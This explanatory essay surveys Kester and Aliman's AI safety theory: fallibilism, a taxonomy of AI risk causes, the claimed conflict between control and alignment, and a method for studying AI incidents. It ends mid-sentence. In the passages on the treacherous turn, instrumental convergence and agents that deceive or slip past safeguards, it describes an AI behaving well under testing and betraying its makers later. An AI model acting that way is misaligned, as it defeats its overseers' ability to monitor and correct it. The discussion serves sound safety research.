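# Leon Kester and Nadisha-Marie Aliman on error-correction, malicious design and AI-made deception

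## The authors and the theory of knowledge behind their work

Leon Kester and Nadisha-Marie Aliman are researchers who have written together since at least 2019 on AI safety, the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. They treat safety as error-correction, which means finding and repairing mistakes in AI systems, in their governance and in how researchers talk about AI risk. They also hold that people who build harmful AI on purpose pose the most important risk, and that fakes made with AI slow the search for truth without ending it. These positions rest on fallibilism, the view that all knowledge may contain errors, so people can improve it but never finally justify it. Kester and Aliman take their version mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch.

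### The authors and their papers

Kester has a doctorate in nuclear physics and has worked for about twenty years on the design of AI systems at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. Rankless' bibliometric profile *Leon Kester* lists eight papers by him on tracking and combining data in sensor networks, and eight on the ethics and social impact of AI. That engineering background may explain why feedback loops come up so often in his work with Aliman.

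Aliman studied computational linguistics at Saarland University and in Stuttgart. She then wrote her doctoral thesis at Utrecht University in 2019 and 2020, in collaboration with TNO, according to the biography in Underline's *Nadisha-Marie Aliman*. On her website, she now describes herself as an independent scientist and philosopher.

Aliman is the first author of most of the joint papers, and several have further co-authors, so a view in them is not necessarily Kester's own. The main joint works from 2020 on are the following, together with one that its journal dates slightly earlier:

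- Aliman, Kester and colleagues (2019), in *Sustainable AI Safety?*, connect AI governance with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The authors themselves cite the article as a 2020 publication.
- Aliman, Elands and colleagues, in *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (2020), divide AI systems into two kinds and discuss the risks of each. The eight authors came from Utrecht, TNO, Louisville, Reykjavik and Delhi.
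- Aliman and Kester's *Artificial Creativity Augmentation* (2020) is about increasing the creativity of people and of machines.
- Aliman and Kester (2020), in *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses*, consider disinformation in virtual-reality journalism.
- Aliman and Kester (2020), in *Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?*, ask whether such fakes endanger truth itself.
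- Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, propose a method for studying AI incidents. The journal version followed in 2021.
- Aliman and Kester (2021), in *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks*, turn to AI-generated material that somebody makes in order to mislead science or engineering.
- Utrecht University lists two unpublished 2024 preprints by the pair, *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?* and *The Deepfake Universe Apocalypse?*, and a 2025 book chapter by Kester, Wernaart and Aliman on the moral programming of extended reality.

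### From goal functions to a feedback loop

The earlier work was about goal functions, which score possible outcomes. An AI system then looks for the actions whose outcomes score best. In the authors' design, people supply the ethical parameters by filling in a blank template before deployment, and they can update it later.

*Sustainable AI Safety?* gave updating a larger role. Aliman and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee lasting AI safety, and that the international community's goals and values may change with time. A goal function that was right when people wrote it can therefore become wrong. They recommended that governance work as a "corrective socio-technological feedback-loop", in which people keep revising both the technology and the rules around it, and said this requires education and strong institutions.

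Aliman's 2020 thesis, *Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety*, describes the loop as a combination of proactive and reactive measures, summed up in the motto "the price of security is eternal creativity". Proactive measures are meant to predict errors before they do harm. One example is red teaming, in which friendly testers play the attacker. Reactive measures deal with failures and attacks that have already happened, and people use what they learn from them in the next round of precautions.

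### Popper on proof, refutation and the future

Popper started from the problem of induction, the question of whether a limited number of observations can establish a general law. He answered that they cannot. A birdwatcher who has correctly recorded a thousand white swans may conclude that all swans are white, yet the next swan may be black. The inference is logically invalid because its premises can all be true while its conclusion is false, and another thousand white swans would not change that.

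Refutation works differently. Suppose that a theory T implies an observation O:

- If T, then O. O does not occur. Therefore T is false. This inference is valid.
- If T, then O. O occurs. Therefore T is true. This inference is invalid, because some other theory may also imply O.

Falsification, Popper's account of testing, rests on the fact that observations can count against a theory but can never prove it. One genuine black swan refutes the law that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. On this account, scientists guess at theories and then try hard to find observations that would refute them.

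In practice, refuting a theory is less straightforward because of a problem named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A theory implies an observation only together with background assumptions, such as that the binoculars work, that the bird is a swan, and that nobody has dyed it. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone does not determine which. Someone who believes that all swans are white can therefore always reject an assumption instead, for example by claiming that a black swan was dyed.

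Aliman and Kester accept this in the post-truth paper. They hold that scientists in practice treat a theory as refuted only after several failures in different contexts, or when a competing theory is available, or both. They still prefer falsification because they consider justification by observation invalid in principle and criticism merely inconclusive. This defence is reasonable, but once scientists must decide which assumption to give up, refutation also depends on their judgement, so the gap between refuting and confirming is narrower than it appears in the swan example.

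Popper also argued that nobody can predict the exact content of a future discovery, because doing so would mean making the discovery now. From this he concluded that "no society can predict, scientifically, its own future states of knowledge", a line that Aliman and colleagues quote in the error-correction paper. People can still predict that new ideas will come, just as an insurer can price burglary cover without knowing what methods future burglars will use.

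Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Popper. In a passage that Aliman and colleagues endorse in the observatory paper, he denies that a good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. The insurer seems to be a counterexample. Deutsch could reply that the insurer's figures hold only until some burglar invents a method that changes the pattern. That reply has some force, but it shows that such figures are fragile, not that they are impossible to give. The authors' safety argument depends only on Popper's weaker claim.

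### Hard-to-vary explanations and degrees of belief

Deutsch, a quantum physicist at Oxford, shares Popper's view of where theories come from. The editor who introduces his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) describes this as the view that theories are "bold conjectures" that evidence tests but does not generate. Deutsch adds a standard for judging the conjectures. For Deutsch, explanatory knowledge consists of accounts of why things are as they are, and an account is good when it is hard to vary, meaning nobody can change its details without spoiling it.

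His stock example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the story would account for winter just as well, because none of its details depend on what winter is like. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year and away from it for another part. This explanation is much harder to change. Without the tilt, the seasons would largely disappear, and the tilt also means that the two hemispheres must have opposite seasons, as they do. Aliman and Kester have this standard in mind when they describe science as an endless, error-corrected search for hard-to-vary explanations.

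The main rival is the Bayesian view, on which evidence raises or lowers degrees of belief. A person begins with some probability for a hypothesis H and revises it after seeing evidence E by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. It rises when the evidence was more likely under the hypothesis than it was overall. Suppose we start by thinking two hypotheses equally likely, that all swans are white and that nine in ten are. If the sightings are a fair sample, each white swan multiplies the odds in favour of "all white" by 1/0.9, so after fifty white swans the odds are about 194 to 1. A Bayesian would count those sightings as strong evidence for "all white" over the other hypothesis, while Popper would say they do nothing to justify it.

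Aliman and colleagues describe a fundamental discrepancy between two views of science and want safety researchers to discuss it openly. In their account, Bayesians and empiricists treat collecting evidence and identifying true beliefs as central to science, while Popper and Deutsch treat explanation and criticism as central. The choice between these views affects how worrying deepfakes look, since a fake recording damages evidence more directly than explanations.

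Aliman and Kester contrast Popperian and Bayesian reasoning more sharply than they need to. A Bayesian keeps Popper's asymmetry, since no run of white swans brings the probability that all swans are white to exactly 1, while a single certain black swan brings it to 0. Bayes' rule can also reproduce what they take from Duhem and Quine. Suppose that reports of black swans are sometimes mistaken, and that such a report is ten times likelier if one swan in ten is not white than if all are white. The first report cuts the odds in favour of "all white" from 194 to 1 to about 19 to 1, so the theory survives. A second independent report cuts them to about 2 to 1, and a third makes them roughly 5 to 1 against. Repeated failure and the presence of a rival bring the theory down, which is close to the rule of practice that Aliman and Kester recommend. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the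 probabilities mean anything when nobody has yet thought of the right hypothesis. The Popperian has the better case there, because Bayes' rule distributes belief only among hypotheses that somebody has proposed.

### Where the authors part from Popper

The authors accept Popper's logic but doubt his psychology. Popper claimed that neither people nor animals ever use induction. In the error-correction paper, Aliman and colleagues prefer David Hume's older formulation, in which induction is a real human habit that lacks a logical foundation. They treat Popper's epistemology as an important guide for science but reject it as an exclusive description of the brain. To describe the brain, they turn to cognitive science, particularly work arguing that its main task is to regulate the body by anticipating the body's needs, largely unconsciously. They also cite research that finds Popperian features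 in a Bayesian model of the brain, so in their view Popperian and Bayesian accounts of the brain need not exclude each other.

Their other reservation concerns creativity. Popper modelled it on Darwinian evolution, with ideas varying blindly and criticism selecting among them. The authors answer that in most forms of creativity the variation is already partly guided. An engineer who wants to stop a leak thinks of seals and valves rather than random objects. The goal narrows the search before the ideas arrive, and expertise narrows it further. Researchers call the degree of this guidance "sightedness", and in biological evolution it is zero. Sudden flashes of insight, which seem irrational, also fit this account, because the unconscious steps that led to the solution disappear before the solution becomes conscious.

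Aliman and colleagues call Popper mistaken about blind variation, but maintain in the same footnote that nobody can predict the content of a novel idea. Their amendment still makes prevention more promising than it would be on Popper's account. If purpose and experience guide an attacker's inventions, defenders who study that attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities can anticipate part of the search, though not its outcome.

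Aliman has continued to revise the theory. Her website for The SriShriNet Institute describes her later epistemology as an incremental refinement of Popper's critical rationalism for the era of deepfakes.

### Deutsch against Goertzel

A dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how far the authors follow Deutsch. In a 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been, and he blamed fundamental errors in what experts believed (Oxford Martin School, 2012). By AGI he means something that creates explanatory knowledge. In the authors' terms, this would be a kind of "Type II" system, one that can consciously create and understand explanations. Deutsch argued that accounts of the mind based on induction cannot explain creativity, and that AGI therefore has to wait for a breakthrough in philosophy.

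Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, replied that the obstacles were more ordinary: too little computing hardware, too little funding, and the difficulty of integrating components into a working system. He also warned that Deutsch's view would slow progress dramatically if many people adopted it.

Aliman and colleagues side with neither man. They think that a Bayesian account of the brain can explain creativity through the guided variation described above, and this removes one of Deutsch's main reasons for requiring new philosophy first. But following Popper's argument, they decline to predict which discipline will produce an artificial creator of explanations, since that would mean predicting a discovery. They point out that the two men agree on something more important, that such a system would deserve rights similar to those of human beings.

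If AGI means broad ability, events since 2012 favour Goertzel, because more hardware and money have produced far more capable systems. These events do not settle the matter under Deutsch's definition, because his critics would first have to show that a system consciously understands the explanations it gives, and skill at tasks is at best indirect evidence of that.

### From fallibilism to safety

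This theory of knowledge implies that AI designers work with fallible knowledge, so their systems and safeguards will contain mistakes they have not noticed. Defenders also cannot foresee every method that attackers will invent. No list of precautions is therefore complete. Aliman and colleagues conclude that AI safety needs both proactive measures and a concrete mechanism for responding to errors, attacks and malicious designs once these "inevitably occur".

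Security testing follows the same logic as the swan example. One successful break-in proves that a system is vulnerable, but a team may attack a system a hundred times without finding a way in and still not know that it is secure. As Aliman and colleagues note, failing to detect a vulnerability does not guarantee that there is none. The authors accept that there will always be errors to correct, and they want institutions strong enough to keep correcting them.

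"Inevitably" is somewhat stronger than the premises allow. An unforeseen failure need not happen just because people cannot foresee every failure, although it is safe to assume one will, given many attackers and many years. A more serious difficulty is that correction requires survivors who notice the error and can still act on it. The authors accept that present kinds of AI could lead to existential risks, and a catastrophe of that size would leave nobody to learn from it. Fallibilism is therefore a strong reason to add a standing means of correction to prevention, but where the harm would be irreversible, protection still has to come mainly from prevention, however incomplete it is.

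## The 2020 paper: two kinds of system, and control against alignment

When Aliman and colleagues wrote *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, researchers disagreed about which AI risks deserved attention first, largely because they expected different things of AI in the near and distant future. The eight authors wanted to correct errors both in the exchange of ideas and in safety work itself. They thought people should state which risk they mean before arguing about it, and that safety work should combine preventive measures with corrective ones, as in the feedback loop some of them had already proposed for governance.

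Without the first kind of correction, two researchers can argue about "dangerous AI" when one means a drone that a criminal has programmed to kill and the other means a machine that forms its own plans. These dangers have different causes and need different defences, so the authors gave them different labels.

### A taxonomy of causes

The labels extend a taxonomy that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of the eight authors, published in 2016. He sorted dangerous AI by the cause of the danger and by whether that cause acts before or after deployment. Aliman and colleagues then divided all systems into two types. In the 2020 paper, Type II systems, which include human beings, can form hypotheses about what could happen, what could have happened and why, and can ask "what if" questions about their own actions. All other systems, including all present-day AI, are Type I.

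| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| People, on purpose | Ia: malicious design, such as hazardous software | Ib: attacks on a system, such as corrupting its data |
| People, by mistake | Ic: design mistakes, such as badly chosen goals | Id: operational failures, such as misread commands |
| Environment | Ie: an AI of unknown source | If: a chance flip of a bit in memory |
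| The system itself, on purpose (Type II only) | IIg | IIh |
| The system itself, by mistake (Type II only) | IIi | IIj |

The external causes also apply to Type II systems, as risks IIa to IIf. Yampolskiy had a single internal category, for systems that become dangerous independently. Aliman and colleagues split it because a system capable of intentions can also make honest mistakes. They cite psychological research showing that people are more willing to credit machines with agency than with experience. Someone with that bias might take an artificial person's mistake for an attack.

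The two types do not correspond to levels of intelligence or danger. An AI that ran the world's financial system better than any human could would still be Type I if it could not ask "what if" in the required sense. The authors think such a system could lead to an existential catastrophe, particularly if somebody deliberately gave it harmful goals.

This classification also affects who gets blamed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to betray its makers. According to Aliman and colleagues, a Type I system by definition cannot betray anyone, so if one seems to, the cause is a design mistake (risk Ic). They point to research suggesting that people who see serious harm tend to look for an intentional culprit, and they do not want people to blame a machine for what its developers did. That is a good reason to separate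 the categories when assigning responsibility. The distinction makes little difference to defence, because a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards needs the same monitoring whether or not it has intentions.

The definition of Type II became stricter within a year. In the 2021 observatory paper, Aliman and colleagues define a Type II system as one that can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge. Consciousness was also part of the idea in 2020, but the authors assumed then that it came with the ability to ask "what if" questions in depth about oneself and others. A chatbot can easily write a list of "what if" questions about its own conduct, which would satisfy a purely behavioural reading of the 2020 wording but would not show that the chatbot consciously understands an explanation.

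### The AI safety paradox

From this division the authors derive what they call the AI safety paradox, that control and value alignment are "conjugate requirements". In physics, position and momentum are conjugate quantities, and the more sharply defined one is, the less sharply defined the other can be. Aliman and colleagues offer no comparable formula and call their own statement metaphorical. Their reasoning can still be set out as an argument with four premises:

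1. A system can share human values fully only if it can model human morality, which requires understanding.
2. A system that understands in this sense also creates new knowledge.
3. Nobody can predict the content of new knowledge, so nobody can fully predict a system that acts on it.
4. People cannot control what they cannot predict.

It follows that a fully aligned system is beyond human control, and that any system people do control is less than fully aligned.

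The first premise depends on the word "fully". A guide dog behaves very well without a theory of ethics, and a narrow AI system could do the same. The premise is more plausible for a system that must judge moral situations nobody has faced before. The 2021 paper accordingly denies only that Type I AI can be aligned across all domains that matter to people. But understanding does not guarantee alignment either, since people understand morality and still disagree about it. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that there is no unique set of human values for a machine to align with. He proposes "bounded" alignment instead, meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He expects no more from a generally intelligent machine than from well-behaved people and trained animals.

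The second premise joins understanding and creation, but a system can have one ability without the other. A Popperian can fairly reply that a student has to guess what a theory means and correct the guess, so understanding already involves creation. But what the student creates is new only to the student, and a teacher can predict it quite well. The third premise follows only if the system produces ideas new to everyone, and understanding human morality may not require such ideas.

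The third premise rests on Popper's argument about future discoveries. It is sound for the content of ideas, but some features of behaviour remain predictable even when the ideas behind it are not. For example, a weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move, but can predict that the program will win and that its bishops will move diagonally.

The fourth premise, that control requires prediction, is the weakest. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. The authors' own feedback loop works on the same principle, so they have particular reason to reject the premise. People can also limit what a system can do, or check its output before acting on it. For example, a computer can verify every line of a mathematical proof that nobody expected.

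Checks of this kind have limits, because an economic policy is much harder to verify than a proof, and a capable system might find a plan that passes inspection and still does harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the fact that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions. Many in AI safety therefore favour defence in depth, the use of several safeguards together. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten and their failures are independent, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through. Control is thus a matter of degree, which the fourth premise leaves out.

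These objections do not rule out a weaker version of the paradox. Aliman and colleagues say in 2020 that people could not control Type II AI in the way they can try to control Type I systems, for example with an ethical goal function. This is plausible, because a system that can rethink its reasons may also rethink the goals its designers gave it. Minai reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He says that a useful general agent needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, and that these attributes would also allow it to deceive and disobey. He calls this a trade-off between safety and utility. The 2021 paper calls Type II AI simply "uncontrollable", a stronger claim that the argument does not establish.

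### What the authors recommend for Type II AI

The recommendations concentrate on risks from malice, either by people (IIa and IIb) or by the system itself (IIg and IIh). To counter malicious design, Aliman and colleagues suggest forming a preventive safety team early and using red teams. For all four risks they want a response team, possibly an international "coalition of the willing" organised by scientists. They also treat a Type II AI as a possible victim as well as a possible threat, and propose encrypting its cognitive processes and passing laws to punish attacks on it.

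To address malice by the system itself, they mainly propose treating it as a person. They recommend a no-harm policy, moral status and legal personhood, along with a trustworthy basis of knowledge during the system's early development. Virtual-reality experiences might help people feel empathy for it. The authors hope for mutual value alignment, in which people and artificial persons influence one another and develop new values together.

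This idea is sensible, because an enslaved being has reason to resist, and rights would give it something to lose from conflict and a lawful way to pursue its interests. But human societies also keep police and courts for those who have rights and harm others anyway. The proposed response teams would have to do similar work against a system that might think much faster than they do. Mutual alignment also means that human values could change. If the artificial side were much more persuasive, "new values" could mean that people had gradually adopted its values, and the authors give no test for telling this apart from moral progress.

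They nevertheless oppose bans on research, partly because a ban would not stop malicious actors from building Type II AI. Their other reason is "requisite variety", the cybernetic principle that a controller needs at least as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance. Artificial persons might contribute ideas that humanity needs to meet global challenges, including AI safety.

The first reason carries less weight if building such a system takes scarce equipment and expertise, because a ban could then at least delay many malicious actors. The second covers the disturbances an artificial person might help with but not those it might cause. The makers of a Type II AI also could not easily correct the decision to create it. Engineers can withdraw a faulty product, but in the authors' view a Type II AI would have rights on a par with humans, so switching it off could amount to killing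 someone. Anyone whose theory is based on error-correction should be especially cautious about such a decision.

### Eternal creativity against artificial stupidity

In the 2021 paper, Aliman and colleagues set their approach, "eternal creativity", against a rival called "artificial stupidity", which would deliberately hold AI to human levels of ability to make it safer. The rival approach comes from work associated with Yampolskiy, who is also a co-author of the paper. Designers already do something similar for convenience. Google Duplex, a telephone assistant, said "hmm" and "uh" to sound natural, and makers of video games weaken computer opponents so that people enjoy playing. The paper compares the two approaches on three points.

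Artificial stupidity and eternal creativity differ on what regulators should look at. Under artificial stupidity, the criterion is intelligence, or performance across tasks. Regulators can measure performance, and a system that far exceeds people is plausibly harder for them to supervise. Under eternal creativity, the criterion is whether a system can consciously create and understand explanations. On this view, superintelligence would differ from human thought only in speed and memory, which people could also gain through technology. This view is right that a high score does not make something a person, but the lack of an agreed test for its criterion is a serious drawback for regulation.

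Supporters of artificial stupidity observe that AI tends to far surpass human performance soon after matching it, and they want a limit in place before people lose control. Eternal creativity would instead increase the abilities of both people and machines. The argument for it is that attackers will not respect a limit, and a defender who does may lack the ideas needed to answer them. Both policies have drawbacks, because a strict human-level limit would rule out discoveries that no person could make, and general enhancement would also help attackers.

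Artificial stupidity would limit a machine's memory, processing and clock speed to match human hardware, and would also build in human biases. Hardware limits have the advantage that an inspector can check them. But human biases seem a poor safety feature, given how much harm biased people do, and limits on single machines don't rule out what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, in which many modest minds together outperform any existing one. Under eternal creativity, it doesn't matter what a system is made of. People and machines are treated as parts of one whole with different functions, in the hope that differences in how they process information will prevent shared blind spots.

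The two approaches share many short-term measures, and the authors accept that neither may solve the long-term problem. A regulator could combine parts of both, for example by limiting systems whose work nobody can check while allowing stronger ones whose work is easy to check.

### Is present-day AI still Type I?

Aliman and colleagues considered it obvious in 2020 and 2021 that all existing AI was Type I. Discoveries made in 2026 make it harder to tell whether existing AI is Type I. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a logical formula of a certain form is satisfied. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, held that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

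Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of it on October 16 without human input, writing 14 million tokens, or word fragments, in the process. Researchers then worked with the model on the presentation. The result comes with a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The publication page lists human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

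In November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Addition and multiplication circuits of polynomial size can compute the determinant, but the proofs show that no circuits of polynomial size can compute the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum circuit size for the permanent of roughly exp((log n)^(4/3)) for an n × n table. A polynomial grows only like exp(k log n) for a fixed k, so this minimum eventually exceeds every polynomial.

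Some of this work even resembles Popper's account of discovery. In August 2026, Anthropic described how a research version of Claude found a new lower bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis. The model first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself as subagents, which ran thousands of numerical tests and reviewed one another's work. An employee who was not a mathematician had set the task and mostly sent encouragement.

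Other evidence points to limits. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently developed, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the human technique, and their best attempts achieved 15% of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. AI can still greatly speed up research without inventing such methods alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluator METR as showing that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress there, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

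Neither kind of evidence settles which type these systems belong to. Most people could not have invented that training method either, and they are still Type II. A proof shows that a system produced new knowledge, but the 2021 definition requires that it did so *consciously*. A critic can accept every theorem and still deny that the system was conscious. The 2020 paper offered a possible link between ability and consciousness, citing the neuroscientist Karl Friston's view that a non-conscious version of himself could not formulate the "hard problem" of consciousness. Formulating the problem no longer works as a test, because language models learn from text in which people have already formulated it many times.

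The word "consciously" therefore means that no evidence about performance can count against the authors' claim, which is awkward for followers of Popper. Aliman has since tried to say what would count against a related claim. In 2020 she and her co-authors wrote that an artificial Type II system must be possible, since no physical law forbids one. In her later solo paper, *Acentric Intelligence*, she holds that no algorithm can reliably create paradigm-shifting explanations of the universe. She considers a non-algorithmic artificial mind possible in theory, but thinks building one in a scientifically transparent way would be at least as hard as building a new universe. She allows that algorithms can find hidden information consistent with existing theories, which presumably covers the 3-SAT result.

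To refute her, an algorithm would have to produce several such explanations in succession, faster than human civilisation does. Its builders would have to disclose how it works, and volunteers would judge the results. This is a real test, but of superintelligence, and no individual human would pass it. Aliman defends the unequal standard partly by arguing that people can freely decline to take part while algorithms have no free choices, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

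The 2026 results cause a more direct problem for the safety paradox. The third premise applies to Claude's algorithm as much as to any human discovery. If Claude is Type I, then Type I systems can also produce unpredictable knowledge, and the paradox no longer separates controllable machines from uncontrollable ones. If Claude is Type II, the authors' view implies that it deserves rights like a human's. It would be better to treat rights and supervision as separate questions. Whether a system is conscious matters greatly for what people owe it, but how closely they need to supervise it depends on what it can do and how well they can check its work.

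## Malicious design and the 2021 method for studying AI incidents

Aliman and colleagues rank malicious design (risk Ia) above every other risk from present-day AI. The 2020 paper argues for this ranking, and the 2021 observatory paper proposes a method for studying real incidents, both malicious and accidental, and preparing for worse ones.

### Why malicious design comes first

The ranking comes from Yampolskiy, the co-author whose taxonomy the group extended. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), he called intentionally malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, mainly because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault. Such a designer can misstate a goal, as a careless developer might, but can also disable the off switch and hide both changes. Yampolskiy also thought that a common objection doesn't apply to this risk. Sceptics say that the feared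 behaviour of future AI is a side effect of how people build it and may never appear, but a malicious builder would want that behaviour.

In 2020 Aliman and colleagues added that the designer of a malicious AI starts with what security researchers call "white-box" access, which means being able to see everything inside the system. The designer can also choose any goal. Sometimes reversing the sign of the function that scores outcomes is enough to make a system malicious. In Yampolskiy's example, a system for curing cancer would then try to cause as many cases as possible.

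Their other argument applies Popper's point about future discoveries to malicious people, whose inventions nobody can predict.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned about a superintelligent system that operates worldwide with badly chosen goals. Aliman and colleagues reply that the same system would be a more pressing concern if an adversary had chosen its goals deliberately. This is plausible as a claim about severity, because the two cases differ only in intention. But priority also depends on probability. Suppose that a hundred well-meaning developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster by mistake, and that one malicious developer is certain to cause one. Even if the malicious disaster is three times as bad, mistakes do more expected harm, by 5 to 3. With only ten well-meaning developers, malice does more. Aliman and colleagues give no probabilities, so they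 show that malice is the worst case but not that it is the most important one.

Unpredictability does not distinguish the two risks either, because developers also fail to foresee their own mistakes. A better argument for separating them is that attackers adapt by looking for ways around new safeguards, whereas software bugs don't change in response.

### Apparent treachery as a design mistake

Yampolskiy's original taxonomy listed the "treacherous turn" under internal causes. Aliman and colleagues limited internal causes to Type II systems, so they reclassified apparent treachery by a Type I system as a design mistake (risk Ic), for which people are responsible.

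They also see "instrumental convergence" as a design mistake. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as money or computing power. In their view, a system could only do this if its developers had given it the necessary reasoning abilities.

That description suits a program written by hand better than a trained model. Developers of current AI choose the data and the rewards, and training produces abilities and tendencies that nobody wrote. The developers are still responsible, much as a drug company is responsible for a side effect it did not intend. But "design mistake" then covers almost any unwanted tendency, and an engineer cannot tell from the label which decision to change.

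### Recording what happened

An AI observatory monitors the effects of AI and informs regulators. Italy, the Czech Republic, Germany and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already had such projects when Aliman and colleagues wrote the 2021 paper. They wanted observatories to record real incidents and work out how those incidents could have been worse. They adapted the second idea from Gordon Woo, who had applied it to earthquakes and terrorist attacks. A plausible way a past event could have turned out worse is called a "downward counterfactual".

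The first step is to record incidents. The authors searched the web for articles from 2018 to 2020, using ten main queries such as "deepfakes", "AI" with "bias" and "AI" with "attack". They sorted the incidents into the taxonomy's four human-caused categories: malicious design (Ia), attacks (Ib), design mistakes (Ic) and operational failures (Id). They also kept a spare category for anything new but did not need it.

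They then grouped similar incidents into clusters. One malicious cluster includes a case in which a fraudster cloned the voice of a British company's chief executive and obtained about $243,000. An accidental cluster includes facial recognition failures that occurred when people began wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. They admit that some incidents are hard to classify, particularly when choosing between Ic and Id.

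### Imagining something worse

In the second step, a preparatory group goes through every incident and tries, within a time limit, to think of a plausible worse version. The group scores the imagined harm from 1 to 5:

- 1: almost no harm
- 2: minor harm
- 3: major harm
- 4: lethal harm
- 5: a risk to humanity's existence

An incident stays if its worse version scores at least 4. A cluster stays if at least one of its incidents does.

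A separate group receives only the clusters and writes short stories about them. Stories about malice describe the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, while stories about accidents describe the designers' goals, the gaps in their knowledge and the unintended effects. The second group then compares its stories with the first group's and adds any it missed. Withholding the first group's ideas until then should keep them from limiting the second group's imagination.

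| Risk | Cluster of real incidents | Worse version that kept it on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | Crime by impersonation | Dropped |
| Ia | Defamation, harassment and sexual blackmail | Suicide of a victim, or murder over a faked crime |
| Ia | Disinformation | Shootings by conspiracy believers, deadly unrest |
| Ia | Voyeurism with fake images | Suicide of a victim |
| Ia | Espionage and profiling | Dropped |
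| Ia | Research on how harmful AI could work | One machine tricks another into a fatal act |
| Ia | Automated disconcertion | Attackers exploit doubt to incite violence |
| Ib | Research on attacking AI systems | Fatal crashes of self-driving vehicles |
| Ic | Algorithmic bias | Dropped |
| Ic | Poor systems that their owners withdrew | Dropped |
| Ic | Police tools that threaten privacy | Dropped |
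| Ic | Tools based on pseudo-science | Dropped |
| Ic | Persuasive AI that distorts beliefs | Dropped |
| Ic | Automated peer pressure | Conformity on social media feeds violence |
| Id | Use in unforeseen conditions | Medical AI fails in a new epidemic |

The authors use "automated peer pressure" to mean social pressure that continues online without anyone deliberately exerting it. The number of clusters falls from 15 to 8. Those for malice and adversarial research fall from 8 to 6, and those for accidents fall from 7 to 2.

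### From the Gabon video to a countermeasure

Automated disconcertion is the doubt that spreads because deepfakes exist, leading people to mistake real recordings for fake ones and fake ones for real. The paper's example is from Gabon. After President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018, the government released a video of his New Year's address, and a false rumour spread that it was a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup in January 2019 but failed.

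Aliman and colleagues say that the false belief was part of the basis for the coup attempt, but how large a part is uncertain. The soldiers complained in their broadcast that the speech raised doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, and his illness could explain those doubts even if nobody thought the video was a deepfake. The case is good evidence that people will reject a real video, but weaker evidence that this rejection caused the coup attempt.

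The authors place the cluster under Ia because malicious design of deepfakes caused the doubt. They mark it as unusual because the doubt can keep spreading without any further action by an attacker. In the worse version, which passes the threshold of 4, somebody waging information warfare presents the general confusion as proof that truth no longer matters, adds AI-made disinformation, and incites killings or even civil war.

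The paper's countermeasures are much vaguer than the threat it describes. It concedes that direct guidelines seem daunting and suggests small steps, beginning with not making the doubt worse. It recommends strong institutions and lifelong education in critical thinking, and cites Finnish schools as a success against disinformation. For the related disinformation cluster, it proposes that journalists keep a public collection of deepfakes they have refuted. That would help against known fakes, but people in Gabon needed a way to confirm that a recording was real, such as a meeting between independent journalists and the president.

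The method works better for harassment. The authors start from a version in which the harassment leads to a death and ask what would have prevented it. They propose software that detects a wave of abuse around a fake video and alerts a human operator, who can ask social services to contact the victim.

### Problems with the ratings

The authors rated the harm themselves and do not report testing whether other people would give the same ratings. If only the three authors took part, at least one of the two separate groups had a single member.

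A basic test would be easy. Two people could each decide, independently, which of the 15 clusters to keep. If both kept eight at random, they would agree on about half by luck, since (8/15)² + (7/15)² is about 0.50. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes the part due to luck:

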